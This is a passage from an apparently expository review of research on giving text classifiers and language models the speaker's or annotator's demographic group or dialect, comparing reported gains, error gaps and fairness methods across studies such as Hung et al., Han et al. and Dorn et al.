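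Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, returned to Hovy's Trustpilot data with a much stronger kind of model. They used BERT, which is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and adapted it as follows:

1. Hide 15% of the words in a large set of reviews and train the model to predict them.
2. At the same time, train it to predict the reviewer's gender or age group.
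3. Train the adapted model on a separate set of reviews to classify sentiment or topic, without telling it anything about the reviewer.

The two losses in the first two steps are on different scales, so the model learns how to weight them. Each loss L enters the total as L/(2σ²) + log σ, where a larger σ means a noisier task and gives it less weight. The log σ term keeps σ from growing so large that the task has almost no weight.

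The most useful part of the study is a control that skips the second step. It is trained on the same reviews but without the reviewer's attribute, so any difference between the two versions must come from the attribute. Hung and colleagues ran every experiment first with a multilingual BERT pretrained on 104 languages, and then with a separate BERT for each of the four languages. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the five countries, for the version that predicts the attribute from the hidden words.

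| Task and attribute | Multilingual, not adapted | Reviews only | Reviews and attribute | One language, not adapted | Reviews only | Reviews and attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, gender | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Topic, gender | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Sentiment, age | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Topic, age | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |

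The reviews alone account for about four-fifths of the total gain from adaptation to gender and age, which raises scores by up to 1.6 points between the first and third columns. Multilingual BERT handles each language less well than a single-language model does, so the reviews may simply have improved its handling of Danish or German. In the single-language models, adding gender raises the scores by 0.5 and 0.2 points, neither of which is significant, and adding age lowers both scores.

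In a further control, Hung and colleagues adapted multilingual BERT to gender using social media posts and to age using blogs, then tested it on English reviews. If the model had learned how men and women write in general, that knowledge should have carried over to the reviews. But scores were lower than after adaptation on reviews. For gender, they fell more when the adaptation used the attribute (by 1.0 point on sentiment and 0.6 on topic) than when it did not (0.8 and 0.2).

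They conclude that demographic information has a negligible effect. Their regression analysis of all the results is slightly more favourable, showing that adapting to gender generally helps but adapting to age does not. Both descriptions are defensible because the gains are so small.

In this study, multilingual BERT's sentiment score was 2.7 points higher on women's reviews than on men's. Training on the reviews reduced the difference to 2.3, and adding gender left it at 2.4.

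None of this tests conditioning, because the finished classifier never receives the reviewer's gender. A model could learn how men and women use "weakness" and still be unable to identify whether a man or a woman wrote a given review.

### Why newer models seem to gain less

One possible reason is that a pretrained model can infer the speaker's group from the text, so adding it is redundant. Texts do carry such information. In *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), when the real author of a text was not among the options, an authorship classifier tended to choose someone who shared the author's demographic characteristics.

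But the inference is weak for a single short text. Even when Hung and colleagues trained BERT specifically to identify a reviewer's gender or age group, its F1 was only about 54 to 67, where guessing would give about 50. That can't replace knowing the answer. (It would be different with a long history of posts. The age estimates from past tweets in the 2017 study had a correlation of 0.83 with true age.)

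Another explanation is that the earlier gains came from extra training text of the right kind. This fits the results for multilingual BERT well, but it can't explain Hovy's gains, because Hovy's mixed and separate embeddings were trained on equal amounts of text from the same website.

The gains may never have been large enough to need much explanation. For gender, Hovy found improvements of 0.24 points on sentiment and 0.48 on topic. In the single-language BERT models, adding the attribute gave 0.5 and 0.2 points. The methods are too different for a close comparison, but the size of the effect has hardly changed, and only the results for age are clearly worse. Hung and colleagues also showed that ordinary training on reviews often helped more than adding the attribute, a control that Hovy did not have.

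A later comparison also found little benefit from group attributes. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, tested a model the size of GPT-2 that keeps a running summary of the speaker's earlier posts. On stance it scored 71.1, compared with 68.6 for a similar model without the summary. Also training it to predict the speaker's age lowered the stance score to 70.8 and the scores on review topics by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The model with only the summary was not significantly better than the one without it.

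BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by the standards of 2026, so these results may not hold for current models. Soni and colleagues left out GPT-4 because nobody could yet pretrain it with information about authors. More basically, the trials may not apply to dialect, because they used age, gender, personality and location. Men and women who review the same companies mostly mean the same things by the same words. A phrase like "his ass" differs in meaning far more between AAE and SAE, so knowing the dialect could help more than knowing the gender. But a text in AAE often reveals its dialect, which makes it more plausible that a good model could infer the relevant information from the text alone.

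### When the average improves and one group loses

Suppose a developer replaces a pooled classifier with separate ones for a majority and a minority group. The majority's classifier improves because it no longer has to fit the minority's language. The minority's classifier gets worse because it has only a ninth as much training data. With invented numbers, the errors on 1,000 new texts might look like this:

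| | Texts | Errors, pooled | Errors, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 900 | 180 (20%) | 162 (18%) |
| Minority | 100 | 20 (20%) | 25 (25%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 187 (18.7%) |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 81.3%, but the minority's errors increase by a quarter, and the accuracy gap between the two groups grows from zero to seven points. The problem would be visible in an equally weighted average of the two groups' accuracies, which falls from 80% to 78.5%. Hovy's test sets contained equal numbers from each group, but even with equal numbers, a two-point gain for one group would hide a one-point loss for the other.

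The same thing happened in a clinical model that Suriyakumar and colleagues trained to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age group lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those groups are small, so the increases mean only about three more misclassified women and one more misclassified man, but the researchers report that the effect also appeared in the test data.

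They point out that developers usually choose between models by overall performance, which in this case would favour the model that harms both groups. Their simplest remedy is to keep the generic model for any group that does better with it. That prevents the harm but still requires knowing each person's group.

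## Trials of adding the speaker's attributes to narrow error gaps

An average over all speakers can hide harm to a small group, so a trial of conditioning should count errors separately for each group. In the most direct trial, Han and colleagues gave a classifier the speaker's group and compared its error gaps with those that remained after balanced training and after attribute removal. They used MOJI, where dialect and sentiment are linked at a 4:1 ratio, and the biographies from *Bias in Bios*.

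### Balancing the groups within each label

Han and colleagues weight the training texts so that all groups count equally within each label:

weight = n_y / (G × n_yg)

Here n_y is the number of texts with label y, n_yg is the number of those texts from group g, and G is the number of groups. On MOJI the formula gives the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 described earlier. About nine in ten nurses in the biographies are women, so a female nurse's biography gets a weight of 0.56 and a male nurse's gets 5.

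The weights are meant to equalise true positive rates. Lowering the cross-entropy loss on happy AAE tweets tends to raise the share that the model gets right, but the two are only loosely connected. A correct answer has a loss of 0.67 if the model gave it a probability of 0.51 and only 0.01 if the probability was 0.99, yet both answers count the same towards the true positive rate.

A stricter scheme, joint balance, also makes every label count equally, so that a rare occupation matters as much as a common one. A developer can apply either scheme by weighting texts or by discarding them. MOJI already has as many happy tweets as sad ones, so the schemes differ only on the biographies:

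| Training on the biographies | Biographies used | Accuracy | Error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Balanced within occupations, by weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Balanced within occupations, by discarding | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Joint balance, by weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint balance, by discarding | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

(Discarding within occupations leaves so few biographies because it keeps the occupations in their original proportions, which means shrinking all of them as much as the most one-sided one.)

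When the data were balanced within occupations, discarding examples worked better than weighting them, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with large networks. Weighting worked better under joint balance and on MOJI, where it gave an accuracy of 74.0% and a gap of 21.5 points, against 71.9% and 23.2 points for discarding. Neither method seems to be consistently better. For their main comparison, Han and colleagues used weighting on MOJI and discarding within occupations on the biographies.

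### One encoder for everyone and one for each group

The gated model starts from a vector x that a frozen, pretrained network has made from the text. For tweets this network is DeepMoji, which learned from millions of uses of emojis. Small trainable encoders then process the vector:

h_shared = E(x)
h_group = E_g(x)
ŷ = C(h_shared, h_group)

E is the shared encoder, E_g is the encoder for the speaker's group, and C is the final classifier. Because E_g differs between groups, the same vector can count as evidence for "happy" in one dialect and for "sad" in the other, but no encoder can recover a distinction that the frozen network has already lost.

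The table gives the results on both datasets, averaged over five runs. The error gap is the root mean square of the gaps in true positive rate, in percentage points. The two "mixed" rows are results for the gated model without balancing, with the group encoders blended as explained below.

| Model | MOJI accuracy | MOJI gap | Biographies accuracy | Biographies gap | Needs the group of each new text |
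| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.0 | 82.3% | 16.0 | No |
| Gate alone | 64.8% | 65.2 | 82.4% | 19.2 | Yes |
| Balancing alone | 74.0% | 21.5 | 79.4% | 9.7 | No |
| Gate and balancing | 74.9% | 13.8 | 79.4% | 9.2 | Yes |
| Gate, mixed equally | 72.7% | 30.2 | 80.8% | 11.6 | No |
| Gate, mixed by tuning | 73.5% | 7.1 | 80.5% | 11.1 | Yes |

### The gate without balancing

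On MOJI, conditioning alone more than doubled the error gap. The gated model mostly labelled AAE tweets happy and SAE tweets sad, which was the pattern in the training data. The test set has equal numbers of tweets in all four combinations of dialect and sentiment. If the gap was the same for happy and sad tweets, the model was right on about 97% of the tweets that fit the pattern and 32% of the others.

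The paper states that the gate alone increases accuracy on both datasets, but in its results accuracy falls by 6.8 points on MOJI and rises by only 0.1 on the biographies. Bayes' rule predicts the fall, because the starting odds the model learned from the skewed data are wrong for a balanced test set.

On test data with the same 4:1 skew as the training data, the estimates of 97% and 32% imply an accuracy of about 84% for the model with the gate. The same calculation gives 81% for the ordinary model. A developer who tested only on such data would have concluded that the gate was an improvement.

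### The gate with balancing

Adding the gate to balanced training cut the MOJI gap from 21.5 points to 13.8 and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The standard deviations of the two gaps across runs were 0.4 and 0.3, so the random seed is an unlikely explanation. The gated model has three times as many parameters as the ordinary one, but size doesn't explain the narrower gap, because an ordinary model made larger than the gated one had a gap of 31.4 without balancing and 20.9 with it.

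This is the best evidence so far that conditioning can narrow an error gap between dialects. It also fits the theory that balancing corrects for label rates that differ between groups, and that the group input helps with words whose meanings differ between groups.

It is evidence about dialect, though, and not about knowing who the speaker is. MOJI's dialect labels come from Blodgett and colleagues' topic model, which assigned them by looking at the words of the tweet. The gate therefore receives nothing that isn't already in the text, although the topic model learned from 59 million tweets and can pick up patterns that a small network misses. The experiment can't show what would happen if a platform supplied the race of a Black speaker who was writing in SAE. (Han and colleagues write that they use only attributes that users have self-identified, which doesn't match how either dataset got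 its labels.)

An experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the case for the gate. Han and colleagues weighted MOJI slightly past balance, so that AAE made up 40% of the happy tweets. The model without a gate, which doesn't need to know the dialect of new tweets, then reached an accuracy of 74.5% and a gap of 11.3 points, narrower than the balanced gated model's 13.8.

If a small skew in the data can remove half of the remaining gap, part of that gap was probably still a tendency to label AAE tweets happy, which can be corrected without dialect-specific meanings. The result is preliminary, and it overstates the benefit because the 40% figure is the one that did best on the test data. The same skew didn't help the gated model.

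On the biographies, the gate made almost no difference once the data were balanced. The gap went from 9.7 points (standard deviation 0.6) to 9.2 (0.2), and accuracy stayed the same. Perhaps men's and women's biographies describe an occupation in much the same words. An ordinary network can also learn the gender from "he" or "she", so supplying it as an input may have been redundant.

### Mixing the encoders to correct the predictions

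The model with the smallest gap on MOJI, 7.1 points, achieved it mostly by using the wrong dialect's encoder, so the result supports conditioning less than it appears to. Han and colleagues took the gated model they had trained on the skewed data, kept its weights fixed and blended the outputs of its two group encoders. They chose a separate blend for each dialect to get the smallest gap on a development set while keeping accuracy above a threshold.

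| Dataset | Weight on the other group's encoder, for one group | Weight on the other group's encoder, for the second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOJI | 64% | 99% |
| Biographies | 38% | 72% |

For tweets in one of the dialects, then, the model made almost no use of the encoder trained on that dialect. This makes sense as a correction, because the AAE encoder has learned to lean towards "happy" and the SAE encoder towards "sad", while the shared encoder can still pick up dialect from the text. Giving an AAE tweet to the SAE encoder shifts the prediction towards "sad", which offsets the lean towards "happy".

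The method resembles the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues analysed, because it uses the true group to adjust the decision after training. Han and colleagues did not compare it with setting separate thresholds for the ordinary model, which would have shown whether the encoders contributed anything. The method also depends on a development set with known dialects. MOJI's development set is balanced like its test set, so tuning on it showed which correction would score well on the test set.

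When the gated model with balanced training was tuned in the same way, no blend did better than using the speaker's own encoder. This suggests that the model's group encoders had learned something useful about each dialect, which is a point in favour of balanced training.

### When the speaker's group is unknown

A platform often doesn't know the speaker's dialect or race. The gated model can still run if it averages over the groups, much as in back-door adjustment. Han and colleagues average inside the network, replacing h_group with the mean of the two encoders' outputs and running the final classifier once. This is an approximation because the later layers are not linear.

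On the biographies, the equal mix cut the gap from 16.0 points to 11.6 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On MOJI, it barely changed the gap (30.2, against 31.0 for the ordinary model). Ideally, all the information about the dialect's label rates would be in the group encoders, where averaging cancels it. A real network can leave some of it in the shared encoder, where averaging doesn't remove it. Landeiro and Culotta enlarged their group features to guard against a similar problem.

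These figures are for the gated model without balancing. The paper reports no results for the balanced version when the group is unknown, so the balanced version's gap of 13.8 points applies only where every new tweet has a dialect label.

### The same comparison with better tuning

Most methods for reducing bias have a setting that trades accuracy against the error gap, such as the strength of the adversary or the number of projections. Each method therefore produces a curve of results, and the outcome of comparing single points depends on which point the researchers chose on each curve. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show that inconsistent choices have distorted comparisons, and propose comparing the areas under the curves instead.

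The gated model's advantage may be partly such an effect. In their limitations section, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the removal methods do better with more tuning. The evidence is in a later paper by much the same group. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *FairLib*, present a software library for these methods and rerun many of them on MOJI:

| Method | Accuracy, original | Gap, original | Accuracy, rerun | Gap, rerun |
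| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.0 | 72.3% | 38.8 |
| Balancing | 74.0% | 21.5 | 75.4% | 12.3 |
| Removal, one adversary | 74.3% | 22.2 | 75.6% | 10.7 |
| Removal, several adversaries | 74.5% | 18.5 | 75.6% | 9.6 |
| Removal, nullspace projection | 68.5% | 33.8 | 73.3% | 14.4 |
| Gate and balancing | 74.9% | 13.8 | – | – |

In the rerun, balancing and both adversarial methods had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than the gated model had in the original paper. The gated model may have improved with tuning too, but it isn't in the table of results, even though the library includes it. The ordinary model's gap differs by almost eight points between the two papers, so small differences between their results are weak evidence.

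On the biographies, balancing was the only method in the rerun that clearly raised accuracy (from 82.3% to 83.8%) while narrowing the gap (from 14.9 points to 9.5). In the original paper, it had lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. In *fairlib*, an earlier version of the same work, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) also plot the trade-off curves and find that almost all the methods perform about equally well on MOJI.

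Combining methods narrows the difference further. In the original paper's appendix, nullspace projection on top of balancing gave a MOJI gap of 15.7 points, though this varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 3.1). On the biographies, it gave a gap of 5.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the gate with joint balance by weighting. Its accuracy was lower on both datasets, by 2.6 points on MOJI and 1.3 on the biographies.

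Balancing itself has performed well. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, varied the AAE share of happy tweets in MOJI from 20% to 80% and tested eight methods. Results changed a lot with the skew for ordinary training and nullspace projection, but were fairly steady for the other methods. Weighting was also one of the two most accurate methods when one sentiment was much more common than the other. Even with no link between dialect and sentiment, the gaps ranged from about 10 to 18 points, so something other than the skew was causing them. Conditioning ought to help in that situation, but the study didn't include the gated model.

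No outside team appears to have repeated the gated experiment, and all these comparisons come from the same circle of researchers. The reduction from 21.5 points to 13.8 is convincing as a comparison within one paper, because both models used the same data and procedure, but it doesn't show that conditioning beats the best alternatives.

### A second opinion on flagged AAE tweets

MOJI gets its labels from emojis, so it can't show how group-specific components behave when annotators have misjudged a dialect. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, tried such a component on hate speech and other toxic tweets. Their system handles a new tweet as follows:

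1. A general BERT classifier decides whether the tweet is toxic. If not, the tweet passes.
2. If the tweet is flagged, Blodgett and colleagues' topic model estimates whether it is in AAE. If the probability is below 0.6, the flag stands.
3. If the tweet seems to be in AAE, a specialised classifier makes the final decision.

The specialised classifier was a BERT model trained first to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets, then on the AAE tweets in the toxicity data. This was meant to resemble priming annotators, in the hope that a model familiar with AAE would judge it better.

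The system can only remove flags from AAE tweets, so it will never flag them more often than the general classifier does, and it will miss at least as many toxic ones. Its value depends on whether it removes the right flags, which is hard to judge from the available labels. Annotators labelled 98% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson corpus toxic, which left only about 13 harmless ones in the test set.

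Halevy and colleagues also compare how often the system flags each dialect, a measure that doesn't depend on the labels. They treat a ratio of the two rates between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. In their combined dataset, annotators had labelled 94% of AAE tweets and 36% of SAE tweets toxic, a ratio of 2.6. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would fail the test, so any system that passes has to contradict the annotators on many AAE tweets.

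The ensemble reportedly improved the fairness measures on every dataset with little effect on classification performance. However, a more equal flagging rate doesn't show that the unflagged tweets were harmless. The specialised classifier was trained on labels from the same annotators as the general one, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from the unlabelled tweets, and only new labels by people who know AAE could confirm it.

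### Later designs

The danger of using a gate without balancing also arises in image models. In a mixture of experts, a network learns which of several components, called experts, should process each input, whereas the gated model chooses by the group label. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) finds that, on face images, the learned gate starts to track the sensitive attribute when some combinations of group and label are rare. Its remedy combines reweighting with a penalty that stops any one group from dominating an expert. Balancing is therefore needed here too, even though this gate is not given the attribute.

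*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) separates the groups more than the gated model does. It trains a representation and a classifier for each subgroup, then selects among these experts when making a prediction. The training deliberately makes the attribute easy to recover from the vector, which is the opposite of attribute removal.

*FairNet* (2025) keeps one model for everyone and adds a small correction to its vectors only when a detector is triggered. The correction is trained to bring together the vectors of examples that have the same label but belong to different groups. Comparing groups within a label avoids the conflict that He and colleagues identified, where removing all differences between groups also removes those that come from their label rates.

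### Teaching the model to recognise dialect

A developer can also encourage a model to represent dialect without ever telling it the dialect of a new text. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, used about 45,000 online posts that people had annotated for five aspects of biased language:

- Offensiveness: whether the post is rude, disrespectful or toxic.
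- Intent: whether the offence is intentional.
- Lewdness: whether the post contains obscene or sexual references.
- Target group: whether the post is directed at a social group.
- Ingroup: whether the author belongs to the group that the post targets.

Their model has one pretrained encoder and a separate output layer for each task. Training alternates between the tasks, one of which is predicting whether the post is in AAE. To classify a new post, the model uses only the output layer for the aspect being predicted. The set-up is almost the same as in adversarial removal, except that training changes the encoder to make dialect easier to predict instead of harder.

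Training the encoder to recognise AAE is meant to stop it from treating the dialect's features as signs of offence. "We was at some random-ass bar", for instance, isn't lewd in AAE. Unlike the gated model, this one has no separate component for each dialect and receives no dialect label in use, so nothing corrects it if it misidentifies a post's dialect.

The table shows the gaps between AAE posts and other posts, in percentage points. Each cell gives the gap in false positive rates, then the gap in true positive rates.

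| Aspect | One aspect | One aspect and dialect | All five aspects | All five and dialect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness | 18.2 / 2.5 | 16.1 / 4.7 | 15.0 / 3.8 | 16.4 / 3.9 |
| Intent | 18.3 / 3.3 | 18.8 / 4.7 | 18.8 / 3.0 | 18.8 / 3.1 |
| Lewdness | 0.3 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 9.0 | 0.8 / 7.1 | 0.5 / 5.9 |
| Target group | 17.8 / 2.8 | 13.8 / 7.3 | 13.7 / 8.2 | 14.9 / 8.4 |
| Ingroup | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 10.8 | 4.4 / 21.3 | 3.3 / 22.1 |

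Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that their models consistently make fairer predictions, but the gaps in error rates are much more mixed. Adding dialect to a model trained on one aspect narrowed the false positive gap for offensiveness and target group, but widened it slightly for the other three aspects. The gap in true positive rates grew for every aspect. When the model already learned all five aspects together, adding dialect made little difference, and it widened the false positive gap for offensiveness from 15.0 points to 16.4.

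The method looks better on F1 than on false positives. Adding dialect to a model that predicts only offensiveness raised F1 on AAE posts from 78.7 to 80.8 and barely changed F1 on other posts (85.4 to 85.1), so the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 4.3. But the false positive rate on AAE posts fell only from 37.2% to 35.4%, a difference of three or four posts among the 191 inoffensive AAE posts in the test set. Training a model on the five aspects together, without dialect, lowered the rate to 33.1%.

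The "perfect" ingroup scores in the second column are meaningless because that model never identified any author as a member of the targeted group, so it failed equally for both dialects. The models that learned to identify some ingroup authors have large gaps because they recognised them more often in AAE posts. The test set has only 38 AAE posts with the ingroup label.

The dialect labels are another weakness. They come from a classifier that Spliethöver and colleagues trained on the Blodgett corpus, where only about 2% of tweets count as AAE. On a test set with that proportion, only 7% of the tweets the classifier labelled AAE had that label in the corpus. Some of the "AAE" posts in the experiment may therefore be other kinds of informal English, which would add noise to both the training and the measured gaps.

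The model could also have used dialect as a shortcut, because the training data weren't balanced. Annotators had labelled 62% of the AAE training posts offensive, compared with 52% of the others, and an encoder that recognises AAE better can make better use of that difference. The true positive rate on offensive AAE posts rose from 91.8% to 93.8%, as one would expect if the model had become more likely to label AAE posts offensive. But that change would also tend to raise false positives, which fell slightly, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the experiment with balanced training data would help to separate the two effects, as it did for the gated model.

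## Experiments that tell a language model who is speaking or who is judging

The models in those trials needed special training to take account of dialect. With a large language model, a developer can name the speaker's dialect in the prompt, the written instructions that accompany the text. This is the easiest form of conditioning, and it looks promising because human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in AAE.

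In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets. They then trained classifiers on the labels and ran them on tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). The classifiers gave AAE tweets labels such as "hate", "offensive" and "abuse" more often than SAE tweets, and had a higher false positive rate for AAE. *Offensive Content Detection in Online Social Platforms* (Okpala, 2024) presents dialect priming, which means naming the dialect in the prompt, as a possible way to reduce the bias. In the 2025 study, it raised the rate of such labels for AAE tweets further.

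(More flags aren't necessarily more mistakes, just as fewer flags weren't necessarily an improvement in the experiment with people. But it's hard to see why a competent reader would find a tweet more hateful after learning its dialect.)

### Why naming the dialect might backfire

One likely reason is that Sap and colleagues gave the human annotators more than the dialect's name. They also told them which words are harmless in AAE, and some of the instructions hinted at the desired answers. A prompt that only names the dialect doesn't specify how it should affect the model's judgment. If the model associates the dialect with hostile people, naming it could make the bias worse. This fits the side-by-side experiment described earlier, where naming each tweet's dialect increased the bias of two of the three models.

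The dialect's name may also act as a clue to the label. Annotators labeled most of the AAE tweets in some well-known corpora offensive. If GPT-4 learned that pattern in training, flagging more AAE tweets would help it match annotators' labels but would be a poor way to detect hate speech. Han and colleagues' gated model relied on the same kind of correlation when they trained it on unbalanced data. If this explanation is right, naming the dialect should bring the model's labels closer to the annotators' labels while increasing the bias.

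Or the model may react to the words "African American" whatever the text says, as many toxicity classifiers do with identity terms. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Who Speaks Matters*. They asked four language models whether each of 3,000 sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit was hateful. They asked again with the sentence attributed to a speaker, as in "The Indian person said", and again with it rewritten in the speaker's dialect. The table shows how often the answer changed.

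| Model | "African-American person said" | "British person said" | African American dialect | British dialect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The British columns serve as a control. Naming an African American speaker changed GPT-4's answers for only about 15 more sentences than naming a British one, a difference of half a percentage point. GPT-4 and the larger Llama model still labeled most of the sentences they had called harmless as harmless, so merely mentioning African Americans doesn't seem to make these models flag much more. The smallest model was far more sensitive, and it reacted to "Indian" almost as strongly as to "African-American".

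This doesn't rule out a stereotype about the dialect, because the sentences with a named speaker were not in AAE. A model might be unaffected by the speaker's race when the text is in standard English and still respond badly when a prompt draws attention to a dialect in the text.

The dialect columns are less informative. Llama-3-8B wrote the dialect versions, and some are caricatures that add new content. For example, it rewrote "I would put it back in after the procedure" as three clauses that include "fo sho" and "ya hear me" and end with a complaint about having no time for mess. Another 372 of the 15,000 rewrites are refusals to generate offensive content, which a classifier would presumably label harmless. Those refusals could explain up to a quarter of GPT-4's changed answers.

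A better experiment would give a model the same AAE tweets with no dialect named, with the right dialect, with a wrong one, and with the right one plus an explanation of the relevant words. If wrongly labeling standard English tweets as AAE also made the model flag more of them, the label itself would be causing the extra flags. If only the explanation reduced false positives, the human annotators probably benefited from being taught about the dialect rather than from being told its name.

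### Telling a model that the speaker belongs to the group

Experiments on reclaimed slurs come close to testing whether an explanation helps. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They chose those that used a slur in a possibly harmless way but that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs in turn.

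Six gender-queer annotators judged the posts, with two annotators per post. Each annotator judged a post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (an insider) and once assuming the author did not (an outsider). They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had.

The definition of harm accounts for part of this difference, because nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur as an insult and attacking a minority, apply only to outsiders. Dorn and colleagues also dropped 88 cases in which the two annotators gave opposite answers. The figures therefore measure how much the speaker's group matters under this definition, and they probably overstate how clear-cut these judgments are for the community.

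Three language models received the same definition and were each tested with three prompts. The plain prompt didn't mention the author. The second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The most detailed prompt also contained four worked examples, each with a score and an explanation. In one, the explanation was that a trans person who describes being called a slur isn't causing harm.

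On insiders' posts, no model's F1 exceeded 0.36 with the plain prompt, or 0.39 when the prompt also said whether the author belonged to the group. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised F1 to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for LLaMA 2. These scores are low, but F1 depends heavily on the proportion of posts that are harmful. A program that flagged every post would score about 0.27 on insiders' posts and 0.90 on outsiders' posts.

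False positive rates are easier to interpret, and they can be estimated from the published precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful) and recall for 464 posts whose wording makes clear that an insider wrote them. All the recall figures are multiples of one-fifteenth, so only about 15 of the posts can have been harmful. The estimates below are rough because the published figures are rounded.

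| Model | Plain prompt | Author's membership stated | Membership and worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Telling the model about the speaker reduced wrong flags for two of the three models, and worked examples helped all three. Mistral became more lenient in general, as it caught about 11 of the 15 harmful posts with the plain prompt but only five with the examples. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 still caught 11. (On outsiders' posts, though, the examples cut GPT-3.5's recall from 0.80 to 0.53.)

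These results point in the opposite direction from Okpala and Cheng's. The prompts stated what the speaker's group membership was supposed to change, which supports the idea that a dialect label fails because it comes without an explanation. The comparison isn't clean, because the group, the texts and some of the models were different. The prompts also described writers only as members of the group, without naming a race that might trigger a stereotype.

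The models also relied too heavily on which slur a post contained. With the plain prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' answers. The models' share fell as the prompts gave more information. Telling a model more about the speaker can therefore make it rely less on a single word, which is the aim of conditioning.

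### When the speaker's group doesn't settle the label

Slurs used by insiders can still be harmful. In most of the harmful posts by insiders in the same data, the author used the slur against somebody else. Chance and colleagues also found that when annotators considered a post derogatory, they tended to give the same answer about reporting it whoever the author was, but they were more likely to change their answer when the slur expressed pride in belonging to the group. With only 100 posts per slur, neither pattern was statistically significant.

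The value of knowing the speaker also varies from slur to slur. Chance and colleagues measured the average difference between Perspective's identity attack score and the share of annotators who would report the post:

| Slur | If the author is an insider | If the author is an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Slur against gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

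Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores were reasonably close to annotators' judgments of the word when an outsider used it but far from their judgments when an insider did, so information about the speaker could help most with insiders' posts. For the slur against gay people, Perspective's scores were equally far from annotators' judgments of insiders' and outsiders' use, so treating every speaker as an outsider can't be its only problem. One post it misjudged was about smoking 20 cigarettes, for which the word is British slang.

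The annotators' disagreement limits how much any model could gain. For posts with the n-word, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17 on whether to report an insider and −0.06 on whether to report an outsider. Alpha can also be low when almost everyone gives the same answer, so the second figure may hide broad agreement that outsiders shouldn't use the word, while the first more likely reflects real disagreement. Dorn and colleagues got much better agreement on insiders' posts (a kappa of 0.80, on a similar scale), but their definition had already settled most of the question that Chance and colleagues left to each annotator.

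### Predicting an individual annotator's label

A model can instead receive the attributes of the person judging the text and predict how that person would label it. When two annotators disagree about a comment, a model that sees only the text must be wrong about at least one of them. Adding each annotator's age, gender or race could in principle let it predict both labels correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether giving a classifier demographic information helps. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) investigated why results differ, using MHS, a dataset of 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people. They randomly split the dataset into training and test sets 1,400 times, with no comment or annotator appearing in both sets. For each split, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the annotator's attributes, then compared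 their AUC.

They measured disagreement about a comment with a formula based on the share p of annotators who chose each of the C labels:

disagreement = −Σ p log p / log C

The disagreement score is 0 if all the annotators agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the labels. With three possible labels, a two-to-one split scores 0.58.

The attributes helped most when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. With three labels (hateful, unclear and not hateful), the gain's correlation with disagreement was −0.32 for the training comments and 0.26 for the test comments. Cai and Zafarani's explanation is that consistent training labels make it easier to learn which annotators tend to give which labels, and that the attributes can explain more when annotators disagree about the test comments. More training data also helped, as did having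 the same combinations of attributes in the training and test sets.

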